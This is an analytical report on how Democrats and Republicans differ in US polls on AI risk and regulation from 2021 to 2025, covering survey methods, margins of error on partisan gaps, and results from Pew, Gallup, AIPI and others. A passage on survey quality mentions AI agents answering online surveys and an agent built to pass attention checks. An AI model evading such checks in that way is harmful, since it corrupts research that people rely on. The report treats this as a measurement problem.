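# How Democrats and Republicans differ in US polls on AI risk and regulation

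## How polls measure party differences on AI

US pollsters have regularly asked the public about artificial intelligence (AI) since 2021, and many publish the results by party as well as for the whole country. These results are the main evidence on whether Democrats and Republicans disagree about AI and whether the disagreement is growing. Reports can reach different conclusions about party differences because they cover different questions. *The AI Safety Majority*, published in June 2026 by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that campaigns for stricter AI policy, calls partisan differences "negligible". AIPI had asked mostly about rules. In November 2025, Anderson and Bishop wrote in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, for the Pew Research Center, that the parties "differ widely" in their trust in the United States to regulate AI.

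### Four kinds of question

Worry is the simplest thing for polls to measure. Anderson and Bishop track responses over several years to a question about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

Support for regulation is separate from worry about AI, since a person can be worried and still doubt that regulation would help. YouGov (2026), an online pollster, used very neutral wording to ask about regulation, with options that included "much more regulated", "somewhat more regulated" and no change.

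Some polls measure trust in those who would make or follow the rules. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) measured how much confidence people had in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Someone who wants strict rules may have no faith in the administration that would enforce them. Confidence in the government can therefore change when control of the White House changes, even if nobody's view of AI has.

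Some polls measure whether people would accept slower AI development while other countries compete. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz 2026) describes a starker choice, in which the polling firm Change Research asked voters whether they wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called American leadership extremely or very important. That question involves no trade-off, so a person who wants the US to lead could still want to keep the rules.

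The partisan gap (the percentage-point difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer) can vary widely within a single poll. In a May survey of voters (Fox News, 2026), 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans gave priority to protecting the public interest. About six in ten Democrats wanted the US to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans preferred that it act alone. Neither question measures salience, or how much AI matters to voters compared with other issues.

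### Who counts as a Democrat

A party breakdown, or crosstab, is a table that splits the answers to a question by the respondents' party. These polls usually classify respondents by the party they say they identify with, so pollsters must decide how to count independents. According to Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026), 45% of adults called themselves independents in 2025, while 27% chose each party. Most of those independents were what pollsters call leaners, people who feel closer to one party. Democratic leaners made up 20% of adults and Republican leaners 15%. Pew counts leaners with the party they lean toward, so its "Democrats" are nearly half the country. AIPI asks independents which way they lean but still counts them as independents. If leaners hold milder views than people who identify with a party outright, Pew will find narrower gaps between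 the parties than AIPI on the same question.

Party membership also changes. Counting independents who lean toward a party, Gallup found Republicans 4 points ahead in party identification in the last quarter of 2024 and Democrats 8 points ahead a year later. When people switch parties, each party's average opinion on AI can change even if nobody has changed their views.

Pollsters also differ in whom they survey. Pew and Gallup survey all adults, Change Research surveys registered voters, and AIPI surveys likely voters, which requires guessing who will turn out. Samples of voters leave out many of the people with no settled opinion. When AIPI offered a choice between banning more powerful AI and not regulating it, 33% of those who had not voted in 2024 or had voted for a minor candidate were unsure, compared with 16% of Harris voters and 20% of Trump voters.

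### Who answers

Pew and Gallup use probability panels, which are standing groups of respondents recruited by random sampling. Pew invites people at randomly chosen home addresses, while Gallup uses both random addresses and random phone dialing. AIPI buys respondents from opt-in panels, whose members signed up for online surveys themselves, and weights the answers so the sample resembles the electorate.

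Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared six samples of about 5,000 adults each, all given the same questionnaire in 2021, with 28 benchmarks, mostly from federal surveys. The average error was 2.6 points on the three probability panels and 5.8 points on the three opt-in samples. Much of the opt-in error seemed to come from "bogus respondents" who made little effort to answer truthfully. In the opt-in samples, 8% of respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% or 2% on the probability panels.

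Careless answers tend to shrink the measured gap between the parties because they are similar in both. If 8% of each party answered without reading, a true gap of 17 points would appear as slightly under 16. That effect is modest, but the share of bad answers may be growing now that AI agents can fill in surveys. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) ran detection tests on seven platforms and found that between 6% and 41% of respondents failed, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. The failure rate on Cint Theorem was 11.8%, based on only 76 respondents. AIPI used a different service from the same company, Cint Exchange, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. This offers some protection, but at least one researcher has built an agent that passes such checks.

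Random recruitment does not guarantee an accurate survey either. Enns and Marshall (2026), who work for a firm that sells both kinds of sample, argue that it no longer indicates whether a survey is accurate. Pew's own test gives them some support, since all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points. Such panels evidently contain too many politically engaged people, who may well be more partisan than average.

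### Who pays

The Pew Charitable Trusts and other donors fund Pew Research Center, which says it does no work for hire and makes no policy recommendations. Gallup ran its 2025 AI survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt set up to strengthen American technology against foreign rivals. The two organizations surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026 for Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments, paid an outside firm for the survey in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) writes its own questionnaires and uses the results in its campaigning. Its January press release, *New Polling* (2026), cites them as proof that voters "want lawmakers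 to act."

A poll's sponsor chooses the questions, the options and arguments people see, and the results that go in the summary. These choices can affect the level of support a good deal. They have less effect on the gap between the parties, because Democrats and Republicans read the same words, and a slant that pushes both equally doesn't change the gap. The exception is wording with a partisan cue. Republican support was 2 points higher than Democratic support on an AIPI question about a safety review that "White House officials" were considering, but 12 points lower on a similar question that didn't mention the White House. The two questions also differ in other ways, so the cue may explain only part of this change.

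Selective emphasis is easier to detect when a pollster publishes its full results. In its report on a June 2026 study, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) calls export controls the widest partisan gap, at 11 points, and charts 15 results by party. The crosstabs, which AIPI to its credit published alongside the report, show a 17-point gap on a question that the chart omits. In 2023 AIPI also paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions and got similar results. This is some evidence that AIPI's panel was sound, but it doesn't test the questions, because YouGov used the same wording.

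### One poll, three gaps

The question with the 17-point gap was one of three forced-choice questions from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI). Each offered a different pair from the same three policies, and respondents had to choose one or answer "not sure". *AI Crosstabs* (AIPI, 2026) gives the full wording. "No regulation" would put no requirements on AI systems and make users solely responsible for illegal activity. The "ban" would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until further research had proved them safe. "Guardrails" would require companies to adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models, including protections against bioweapons and loss of human control. The sample was 1,007 likely voters, including 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans.

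| Options | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (Democrats higher) | Margin of error on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation or ban | Ban | 73% | 56% | 17 points | ±9.5 |
| Ban or guardrails | Ban | 26% | 18% | 8 points | ±8.3 |
| No regulation or guardrails | Guardrails | 82% | 77% | 5 points | ±8.1 |

The gap between the parties was 17, 8 or 5 points depending on the question, even though the same people answered over the same two days. The gap varied because of how people responded when the moderate option was removed. When guardrails were an option, 9% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats chose no regulation. When the only alternative was a ban, 24% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats did. Most Republicans want some rules, but they are more likely than Democrats to prefer no rules to a ban.

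Even the direction of the party gap depends on which answer one quotes. When asked to choose between a ban and guardrails, Democrats were 8 points more likely than Republicans to pick the ban and 5 points less likely to pick guardrails (64% to 69%).

The Democrats and Republicans in AIPI's poll also differed in gender. Women made up 64% of the Democrats and 47% of the Republicans, and women were 10 points more likely than men to choose the ban over no regulation. The difference in gender could account for at most about 2 points of the 17-point gap between the parties.

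### Could the gaps be chance?

The margin of error is the range within which chance in sampling should keep a result 95% of the time. The figure that pollsters print applies to the whole sample. As Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error in election polls* explains, it is wider for any subgroup, and a difference between two figures needs a margin of its own. For the gap between two parties, the margin is:

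1.96 × √(d × (p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of Democrats and Republicans who gave the answer, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of each in the sample, and d is the design effect, an allowance for weighting. Weighting reduces precision because it makes some people's answers count for more than others'. AIPI interviewed 55 Hispanic voters, about 5% of its sample, and weighted them up to 11%, so each answer counts roughly double, which also magnifies any differences between those 55 and Hispanic voters overall.

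AIPI does not state d, but it can be calculated from the poll's margin of error. A simple random sample of 1,007 people would have a margin of 3.1 points, and AIPI reports 4.2. Squaring the ratio of the two margins gives a d of about 1.85. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports a similar d, 1.67, for its own AI poll. Some pollsters leave d out of their margins of error. Bryson Gillette weighted the data from its poll of 2,000 adults for FLI but reported a margin of 2.2 points, the same as for a simple random sample.

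For the 17-point gap, the two terms inside the brackets are 0.73 × 0.27/362 and 0.56 × 0.44/339, which add up to 0.00127. Multiplying by 1.85, taking the square root and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.095, or 9.5 points. The true gap is therefore probably between 7 and 27 points, a wide range that excludes zero. The 8-point gap falls just short of its margin of 8.3. Without the allowance for weighting, that margin would have been 6.1 and the gap would have looked statistically significant. The 5-point gap is well inside its margin, so the parties may agree, but a true gap of 13 points would also be compatible with the result.

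This analysis treats AIPI's volunteers as if they were a random sample with extra noise. It accounts only for chance error, and opt-in panels introduce other errors as well.

A claim that a gap is growing needs even stronger evidence, because both polls contribute error. Between two polls like AIPI's, the gap would have to change by about 13 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Larger samples reduce this error. Pew's June 2025 survey had 5,023 respondents, nearly all of whom fall into one party or the other when leaners are included. If d were again 1.85, the margin of error would be about 4 points on a party gap and between 5 and 6 points on a change in the gap between two such surveys. Smaller changes can still be meaningful if they continue in the same direction over several polls, which is the pattern Pew Research Center advises readers to look for.

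## 2021 to 2024: Republicans worry more, Democrats favor regulation more

While Joe Biden was president, Republicans worried more about AI than Democrats did but were less keen on government regulation of it. Pew found this pattern in a survey of 10,260 adults in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. *AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022) reported that 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Pew also asked whether people were more concerned that the government would go too far or not far enough in regulating each of six technologies, including driverless cars, facial recognition by police and gene editing. *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars* (NHPR, 2022) reported that, on average, 61% of Republicans were more worried that it would go too far, while 64%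 of Democrats were more worried that it would not go far enough.

### Worry rose in both parties

Between 2021 and August 2023, concern about AI in daily life rose from 45% to 59% among Republicans and from 31% to 46% among Democrats, according to the trend in Anderson and Bishop. The gap between the parties hardly changed, going from 14 points to 13. If weighting reduced Pew's precision as much as it reduced AIPI's in 2026, the margin of error on each gap is just under 3 points, so chance can't explain a gap of this size.

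Most of the rise came after ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* puts concern among all adults at 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023.

Education explains little of the 14-point gap between Republicans and Democrats. In 2021, 40% of adults without a bachelor's degree were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 32% of graduates. Even if the share of graduates had been 20 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, that would account for less than 2 of the 14 points.

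An Ipsos poll in April 2023 found a difference in the same direction. *Americans hold mixed opinions on AI* (Ipsos, 2023) reports that the company interviewed 1,008 adults from a probability panel, including 286 Republicans and 292 Democrats. AI's net favorability, the share of people with a favorable view minus the share with an unfavorable one, was +5 among Democrats and −19 among Republicans, according to *How do Americans feel about generative AI?* (Jackson, Feldman and Mendez, 2023). The parties may have differed by only about 12 points in each share, because net favorability counts anyone who moves from favorable to unfavorable twice, so the 24-point gap isn't directly comparable with Pew's smaller one. Jackson and colleagues concluded that polarization was "not an issue for AI yet", partly because the parties were further apart on social media companies (−19 and −51).

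### Does AI threaten humanity?

The parties were much closer on whether AI threatens the human race. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) launched in August 2023 with an online YouGov poll of 1,001 voters, conducted from July 18 to 21. *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reports that 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats believe AI could eventually pose such a threat. A 3-point gap in a sample of this size could easily be chance.

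The release also makes people's concern sound stronger than it was. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024) lists the full responses. YouGov had asked how concerned people were about the threat, and the overall figure of 76% combines 24% who were extremely concerned, 19% who were very concerned and 33% who were only somewhat concerned. Including the last group brings both parties' figures closer to 100%, which could hide a difference in how strongly they felt.

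Press coverage of this poll gives conflicting figures for the share of voters who wanted to slow AI down. AIPI's release says 72% preferred slowing down and 8% speeding up, and Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) repeats those numbers. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development* has 82% and 8%. AI Impacts lists two separate questions from the same poll:

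- On one, 72% wanted to slow down the development and deployment of AI, and 12% wanted to develop and deploy it more quickly.
- On the other, which came with brief arguments, 82% wanted to "go slowly and deliberately" and 8% wanted to speed up.

AIPI's release apparently took the 72% from one question and the 8% from the other. The Examiner's two numbers come from the same question, but going slowly and deliberately is a milder position than slowing down.

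The AI Policy Institute's release gives two figures for the same question about an accidental catastrophe, 83% in its opening lines and 86% further down. The second is probably right, because the answers AI Impacts lists (28% extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely) add up to 86%, although the institute has kept 83% on its home page. The release doesn't break down the results on slowing AI or on catastrophe by party, so the poll's only evidence that the two parties are equally worried is the question about humanity's survival.

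### Limits on companies or a new agency

In the same poll, voters favored a federal agency to regulate AI by 56% to 14%, or 4 to 1, but Republicans favored it by only 2 to 1. In a second release, the AI Policy Institute reported that Republicans also supported a legally enforced pause on AI research by 2 to 1, about the same as voters overall (49% to 25%). Republicans were apparently as willing as other voters to pause AI research by law, but less willing to create an agency to regulate AI.

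A September 2023 survey for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university group that studies economic regulation, shows the same distinction more clearly. The polling firm SSRS interviewed 1,006 adults. The results below come from the group's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023).

| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (Democrats higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
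| Prevent big tech from controlling all aspects of AI | 76% | 76% | 0 points |
| Break up the big AI companies | 71% | 67% | 4 points |
| Regulate big tech companies as public utilities | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Create a team of government AI experts | 86% | 65% | 21 points |
| Have a federal agency regulate AI | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Use government experts rather than contractors, after hearing that government is "too big" | 82% | 44% | 38 points |

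If about 300 people in each party answered, gaps of up to about 8 points could be due to chance. The parties therefore showed no clear difference on measures against large companies, even severe ones. They differed by more than 20 points on measures that would give the government new staff or a new role. Public utilities also need a regulator, but that question emphasized the companies and their prices.

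The last row shows that an argument against government can lower support for regulation, especially among Republicans. Democratic support for government experts was 4 points lower than on the plainer question, while Republican support was 21 points lower. The argument may not explain the whole drop, because the format also changed from supporting or opposing a proposal to choosing between two statements. Vanderbilt's wording leaned the other way in most of its survey, telling people about the dominance of big tech before asking what to do about it. The question about a federal agency came first, without that introduction, so its 22-point gap is the more useful figure.

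Polls that didn't name a specific regulator found smaller gaps. In May 2023, YouGov found that 79% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI somewhat or heavily. That month the advocacy group Tech Oversight asked whether Congress or tech companies should decide. In its *By 2-to-1 margin, voters nationwide want Congress to regulate AI* (2023), Democrats chose Congress by 42% to 22% and Republicans by 43% to 17%. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reviewed about 28 polls and concluded that support for regulation was similar in the two parties. This fits the answers to general questions, but the gap was wider when pollsters asked how much the government should do. An Ipsos poll found that 45% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted it to play a major role in overseeing AI, while another 53% of Republicans wanted a minor role, according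 to Voice of the People's *Current Polling on the Government's Role in Regulating AI*.

### Why worried people may not want a regulator

Many Republicans distrusted both AI companies and the federal government, so a federal regulator would have offered them little reassurance. Ipsos' *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (2023) reports that in a June 2023 survey of 1,023 adults, 86% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats did not trust the companies. But 88% of Republicans also didn't trust the federal government to regulate AI, compared with 53% of Democrats. That 35-point gap, with a margin of error of about 7 points, was far larger than the gaps on worry.

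Republicans may have distrusted government in general or Biden's in particular. Pew's 2021 survey gives some support to the first explanation. Even on robotic exoskeletons for manual workers, which were not a major campaign issue, 67% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats were more concerned about too much regulation than too little. But all these surveys took place under a Democratic president, so distrust of Biden's government could also explain the results.

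Republicans may also have had different dangers in mind than Democrats. In 2021 they were more negative than Democrats about the algorithms that social media companies use to find false information. The questions included whether these algorithms censor political views. People who fear that AI will be used to censor their side have little reason to want their political opponents overseeing it.

Even so, most Republicans did not prefer to leave AI alone. In July 2023, Pew asked people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far or not far enough in regulating chatbots. Governing reported that only 39% of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats chose too far. The Republican figure is well below the 61% average from 2021, perhaps because growing worry had made Republicans more open to rules. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because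 the 2021 average covered six other technologies and Pew put the 2023 question only to people who had heard of ChatGPT.

Ipsos had posed a similar choice in April 2023, with stronger wording. It asked whether the greater threat was unchecked AI development that drives disinformation and economic chaos or government intervention that slows down American AI. Unchecked development was the choice of 75%, and government intervention of 21%. Jackson and colleagues give no party split. On Pew's plainer question, the result for everyone who answered was 67% to 31% (Pew Research Center, 2023), so the mention of chaos may have swayed some people who were wary of regulation.

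### Candidates and China in 2024

In January 2024 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked 1,021 voters whether they trusted Biden or Donald Trump more on AI. *New Poll* reports that 32% chose Biden, 29% chose Trump, 3% trusted both equally and 36% were not sure. AIPI took this as a sign that voters were not polarized on AI. The large unsure group, which included 25% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans, suggests that many people had not yet associated AI with either candidate. The near tie is much weaker evidence of low polarization, because it would also appear if everyone with an opinion had picked their own party's candidate.

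The same poll found that 76% of voters, including 71% of Republicans, would prefer a candidate who supported regulating AI to one who favored a hands-off approach. The two answers add up to 100%, so the published result doesn't include a share of voters with no preference. It also doesn't show whether AI would have changed anyone's vote.

The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey* of 1,053 people, dated May 3 and apparently from 2024, found Republicans more worried about AI than Democrats but less likely to call its regulation important. Among Republicans, 73% were more concerned than excited about AI and 68% called regulation important, compared with 53% and 80% of Democrats. Republicans were also much more likely to say it would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly (76% to 43%). With a third of the sample in each party, the margin of error on these gaps would be about 10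 or 11 points. The 33-point gap on slowing AI is too large to be chance, but it is far larger than the gaps on worry in Pew's surveys. Because AIPI drew its sample from opt-in web panels, the direction of the gap is more believable than its size.

Competition with China divided the parties less than a new agency did. In late June 2024, AIPI asked 1,040 people to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. According to TIME, 75% of each party chose the careful approach. The wording contributed to this agreement, because AIPI described that approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. A Republican who cared mainly about national security could choose it without wanting much regulation at home.

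Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support one kind of government restriction, a ban on exporting powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. In the June poll, 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats supported a ban, compared with 76% and 60% in the May survey.

### Biden's executive order

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI that included testing requirements for powerful models. The AI Policy Institute polled 1,132 registered voters soon afterward, and 69% supported the order, including 64% of Republicans. In July 2024, the Republican platform promised to repeal the order, calling it a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" (Fortune, 2024).

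That month AIPI asked nearly 1,000 people about repeal and other policies for a second Trump term. Robertson (2024), in the POLITICO newsletter issue *What voters want on AI from Trump*, reported that 43% of Republicans favored repealing the order, 20 points more than among Democrats. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that Republicans had turned against the order since 2023. Fewer than half wanted to repeal it even after their party had promised to, and asking people whether they support a new order is different from asking whether they want to repeal it later.

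Mentioning a president did not always divide the parties. AIPI also asked how strictly Trump should regulate AI if he won, and 30% of Biden voters and 31% of Trump voters wanted rules as strict as possible. Removing some barriers while adding safety rules appealed to 35% of Biden voters and 44% of Trump voters. Only 5% of Biden voters and 3% of Trump voters wanted to remove all regulations. Repeal was different because it meant taking sides on something Biden had already done. The question's wording, which Robertson doesn't give exactly, may also have contributed to the divide.

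## 2025: equal worry and shared support for safety rules

Donald Trump returned to the White House on January 20, 2025, and repealed Biden's executive order on AI the same day. Three days later he signed an order to remove barriers to American AI development, moving federal policy away from new regulation.

By summer 2025, Republicans no longer worried more about AI than Democrats did. Anderson and Bishop report that in a Pew survey of 5,023 adults from June 9 to 15, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In 2023 the Republican figure had been 13 points higher than the Democratic one, but it then fell by 9 points while the Democratic figure rose by 5. The national figure fell only from 52% to 50%, so the change is visible only when the results are broken down by party.

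The 14-point change in the party gap since 2023 is too large to be due to chance. Pew Research Center (2025) gives a margin of error of 1.6 points for the whole June sample, which implies a design effect of about 1.3. The margin of error on the change in the gap is then between 4 and 5 points. People switching parties can't explain much of the change either. If one in twenty Republicans had left the party, and all of those who left had been worried about AI, Republican worry would have fallen only from 59% to 57%.

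The change of president could explain the decline in Republican worry, since Republicans may feel easier about a technology when their own party is in charge. But the comparison runs from August 2023 to June 2025, so the decline could have started before the election. Democratic worry was already rising before the election, by 15 points between 2021 and 2023.

Democrats and Republicans also gave similar answers to other questions about worry. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a telephone poll of 1,562 adults in early April, in which 50% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In October 2025 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults online, and 85% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans saw AI as risky for society.

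### Could AI end the human race?

Democrats were slightly more worried than Republicans that AI would cause the end of the human race. In March 2025, YouGov asked 1,132 adult citizens how concerned they were about this, and 14% were very concerned and 23% somewhat concerned (YouGov, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). By late June the total had risen from 37% to 43% (YouGov, 2025), but each poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, so a 6-point rise is close to the largest that chance could produce.

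YouGov's article on the rise gives no party split, but YouGov did report splits on related questions. In the March poll, 41% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans expected AI to affect society negatively. In a separate survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, though the question was not specifically about AI.

Two polls that asked about AI and humanity's future found 7-point gaps between Democrats and Republicans. UMass Amherst's *Views on DEI, Trans Rights, Higher Education, and AI* (2025) surveyed a YouGov sample of 1,000 in April. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis et al., 2025) reports that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans in that poll believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. In an August Reuters/Ipsos survey of 4,446 adults from a probability panel, 65% of Democrats and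 58% of Republicans agreed that AI's uncontrollable effects could be harmful enough to put humankind's future at risk (full tables in Ipsos, 2025). Only the Ipsos gap is clearly larger than chance would explain, because its sample was more than four times as big.

The overall level of worry depended heavily on the wording, but the party gap varied much less. In the Ipsos poll, 58% of all adults agreed that AI "may" put humankind at risk, well above either of YouGov's totals for concern that it will end the human race. The Ipsos statement is easier to agree with because it makes a weaker claim.

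### Trust in the US to regulate AI

Democrats and Republicans differed far more in their trust in US regulation of AI than in their worry about AI. In a Pew survey of 3,605 adults in late March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 38% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats distrusted it to do so.

Under Biden it had been the other way round, with 88% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats distrusting the federal government on AI in Ipsos' June 2023 poll. Pew's question isn't equivalent, because it asked about "the U.S.", which some people may take to mean the country as a whole. But wording alone is unlikely to explain why Republican distrust was 50 points lower in Pew's survey. Much of the Republican distrust in 2023 was probably aimed at Biden's government rather than government in general.

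Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 33% of Republicans. Democrats trusted the EU more than they trusted the United States. Most people in both parties distrusted China.

Answers about whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI can reflect trust in the government as well as support for rules. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 83% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans said the government was not doing enough. Some of that 26-point gap may reflect stronger Democratic support for regulation, but Democrats also had reason to judge the new administration harshly on any issue. Only 19% of Republicans said the government was doing enough, and 24% gave no opinion.

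### Rules even if AI develops more slowly

In Gallup's survey of April and May 2025, 80% of respondents wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred faster development and 11% were unsure. Support for maintaining the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

Agreement was broad, but the phrase "maintain rules" is vague. Vigers and Lall point out that the poll didn't explore which rules people wanted to keep. One person may have been thinking of tests for powerful models and another of laws against data theft. The word "maintain" also implies that the rules already exist, which makes them more appealing to anyone wary of change. The result is good evidence that few people in either party wanted to give up safety for speed, but weak evidence of support for any particular law.

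Fewer people supported a role for the government than supported having rules. While 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, 54% said the US government should write them, and 53% wanted companies to draw up a shared set. As for safety tests, 72% wanted independent experts to run them, and 48% wanted the government to.

Stricter wording lowered support, but a majority still favored rules. According to Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025), 62% of voters in a March poll wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair" even if these slowed innovation, and 20% wanted fewer rules. Majorities of both parties and of independents favored regulation. Yet 80% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats also thought it worthwhile to try to preserve America's lead over China, so many Republicans evidently wanted both the lead and the rules.

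The parties disagreed more about working with other countries. In Gallup's survey, 58% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans wanted the US to develop AI with a broad group of allies and friendly countries. But only 19% of Republicans wanted the US to work alone, and others preferred a smaller group of its closest allies.

### Building superhuman AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a poll about systems far more powerful than those most surveys cover. Bryson Gillette had surveyed 2,000 adults between September 29 and October 5. The headline results appear in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025):

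- 64% said that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. This includes 30% who chose never.
- 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 12% opposed it.

FLI also says that only 5% supported the "status quo of fast, unregulated development". That figure covers people who wanted development "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette also counted people who wanted development to proceed through normal business processes, which is arguably closer to the real status quo. Together the two groups made up 17% of adults for expert-level AI and 16% for superhuman AI, which is still low but about three times FLI's figure.

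Bryson Gillette's report ranks policies by party but gives almost no party percentages. "Heavily regulated development" came first among both Democrats and Republicans. Democrats ranked pharmaceutical-style regulation second and software-style regulation third, and Republicans reversed the two. A shared first choice is weak evidence about the size of the partisan gap, since a policy could come first with 85% support in one party and 60% in the other.

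People rated each policy separately, so they could support conflicting ones. Among those who work in AI, 52% backed unrestricted development and at least as many backed heavy regulation, so some must have backed both.

The small group of respondents who were content with current AI development leaned Republican. Republicans made up 45% of the group for expert-level AI and 47% for superhuman AI. If Republicans were 35% to 40% of the whole sample, only about a fifth of them were in the group. The group was also about two-thirds male, which may explain part of its partisan lean.

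The poll's introductory text may have influenced people's answers. It described superhuman AI as exceeding the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Respondents read that companies including Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, and that many AI researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or even weeks. The text ended by contrasting "enormous benefits" with "extreme risks". People also rated reasons for and against building such systems, including an end to disease and the extinction of humanity.

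The text that FLI's poll gave respondents is balanced in form, but it included the view that superhuman AI could arrive suddenly and didn't mention researchers who doubt it. That gives people with no settled opinion a reason for caution. The benefits it mentioned may have had the opposite effect, and without a comparison group that skipped the text, the size of the effect is unknown. YouGov's March poll asked a plain question about regulation, and 41% wanted AI to be much more regulated and 30% somewhat more. The total, 71%, is close to FLI's 73%, but FLI's "heavily regulated" is a stronger position than "somewhat more". FLI's poll is therefore better evidence that people favor caution than of how much caution they would choose unprompted.

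### After hearing both sides

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports a survey of 1,202 adults from opt-in panels. The survey ran from July 30 to August 7, 2025, shortly after the White House's AI Action Plan had recommended against regulation. The program gives respondents a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal before asking for a decision. Experts from both sides review the material.

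| Proposal | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Independents in favor | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test AI that makes important decisions about people before its release | 81% | 84% | 63% | 3 points (Republicans higher) |
| Let the government audit such AI after release | 78% | 82% | 65% | 4 points (Republicans higher) |
| Make companies tell the government how they trained their AI | 76% | 77% | 61% | 1 point (Republicans higher) |
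| Require labels on deepfakes | 81% | 83% | 65% | 2 points (Republicans higher) |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign ads | 78% | 83% | 75% | 5 points (Republicans higher) |
| Seek a treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision | 77% | 75% | 63% | 2 points (Democrats higher) |

With nearly 500 people in each party, the margin of error on these gaps would be about 5 points, so chance could explain any of them. Independents differed much more from both parties, and fewer of them had read or heard at least some about recent AI developments (53%, compared with 71% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans).

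Most Republicans favored testing even after reading an argument that appealed to distrust of government. The last argument people read before voting on the proposal was that it would give "Federal bureaucrats excessive power". Both parties found this the most convincing of the five arguments against testing (73% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats), yet 84% of Republicans still favored the proposal. In Vanderbilt's 2023 survey, Republican support for government AI experts was 21 points lower when the question included an argument that government was too big.

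Several differences between the two surveys could explain this. By 2025 the bureaucrats worked for a Republican president. The proposal in the University of Maryland survey also allowed an independent third party to run the tests, though the summary in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) omits this and calls the tests "government-run". Republicans may have found outside testers easier to accept than a new federal staff.

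Some of the support was mild, but the final question asked only whether people favored or opposed each proposal. 76% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats rated testing above 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". The proposals also dealt mainly with current uses of AI, such as loan decisions and fake videos, so the agreement may not extend to limits on building more powerful systems.

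### How strongly people felt

The parties were further apart when pollsters asked about strict regulation without presenting arguments. In the UMass Amherst poll, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly. Eichen and colleagues describe the parties as "of one mind", but the 12-point gap is probably real, since the margin of error would be about 9 points if a third of the sample belonged to each party.

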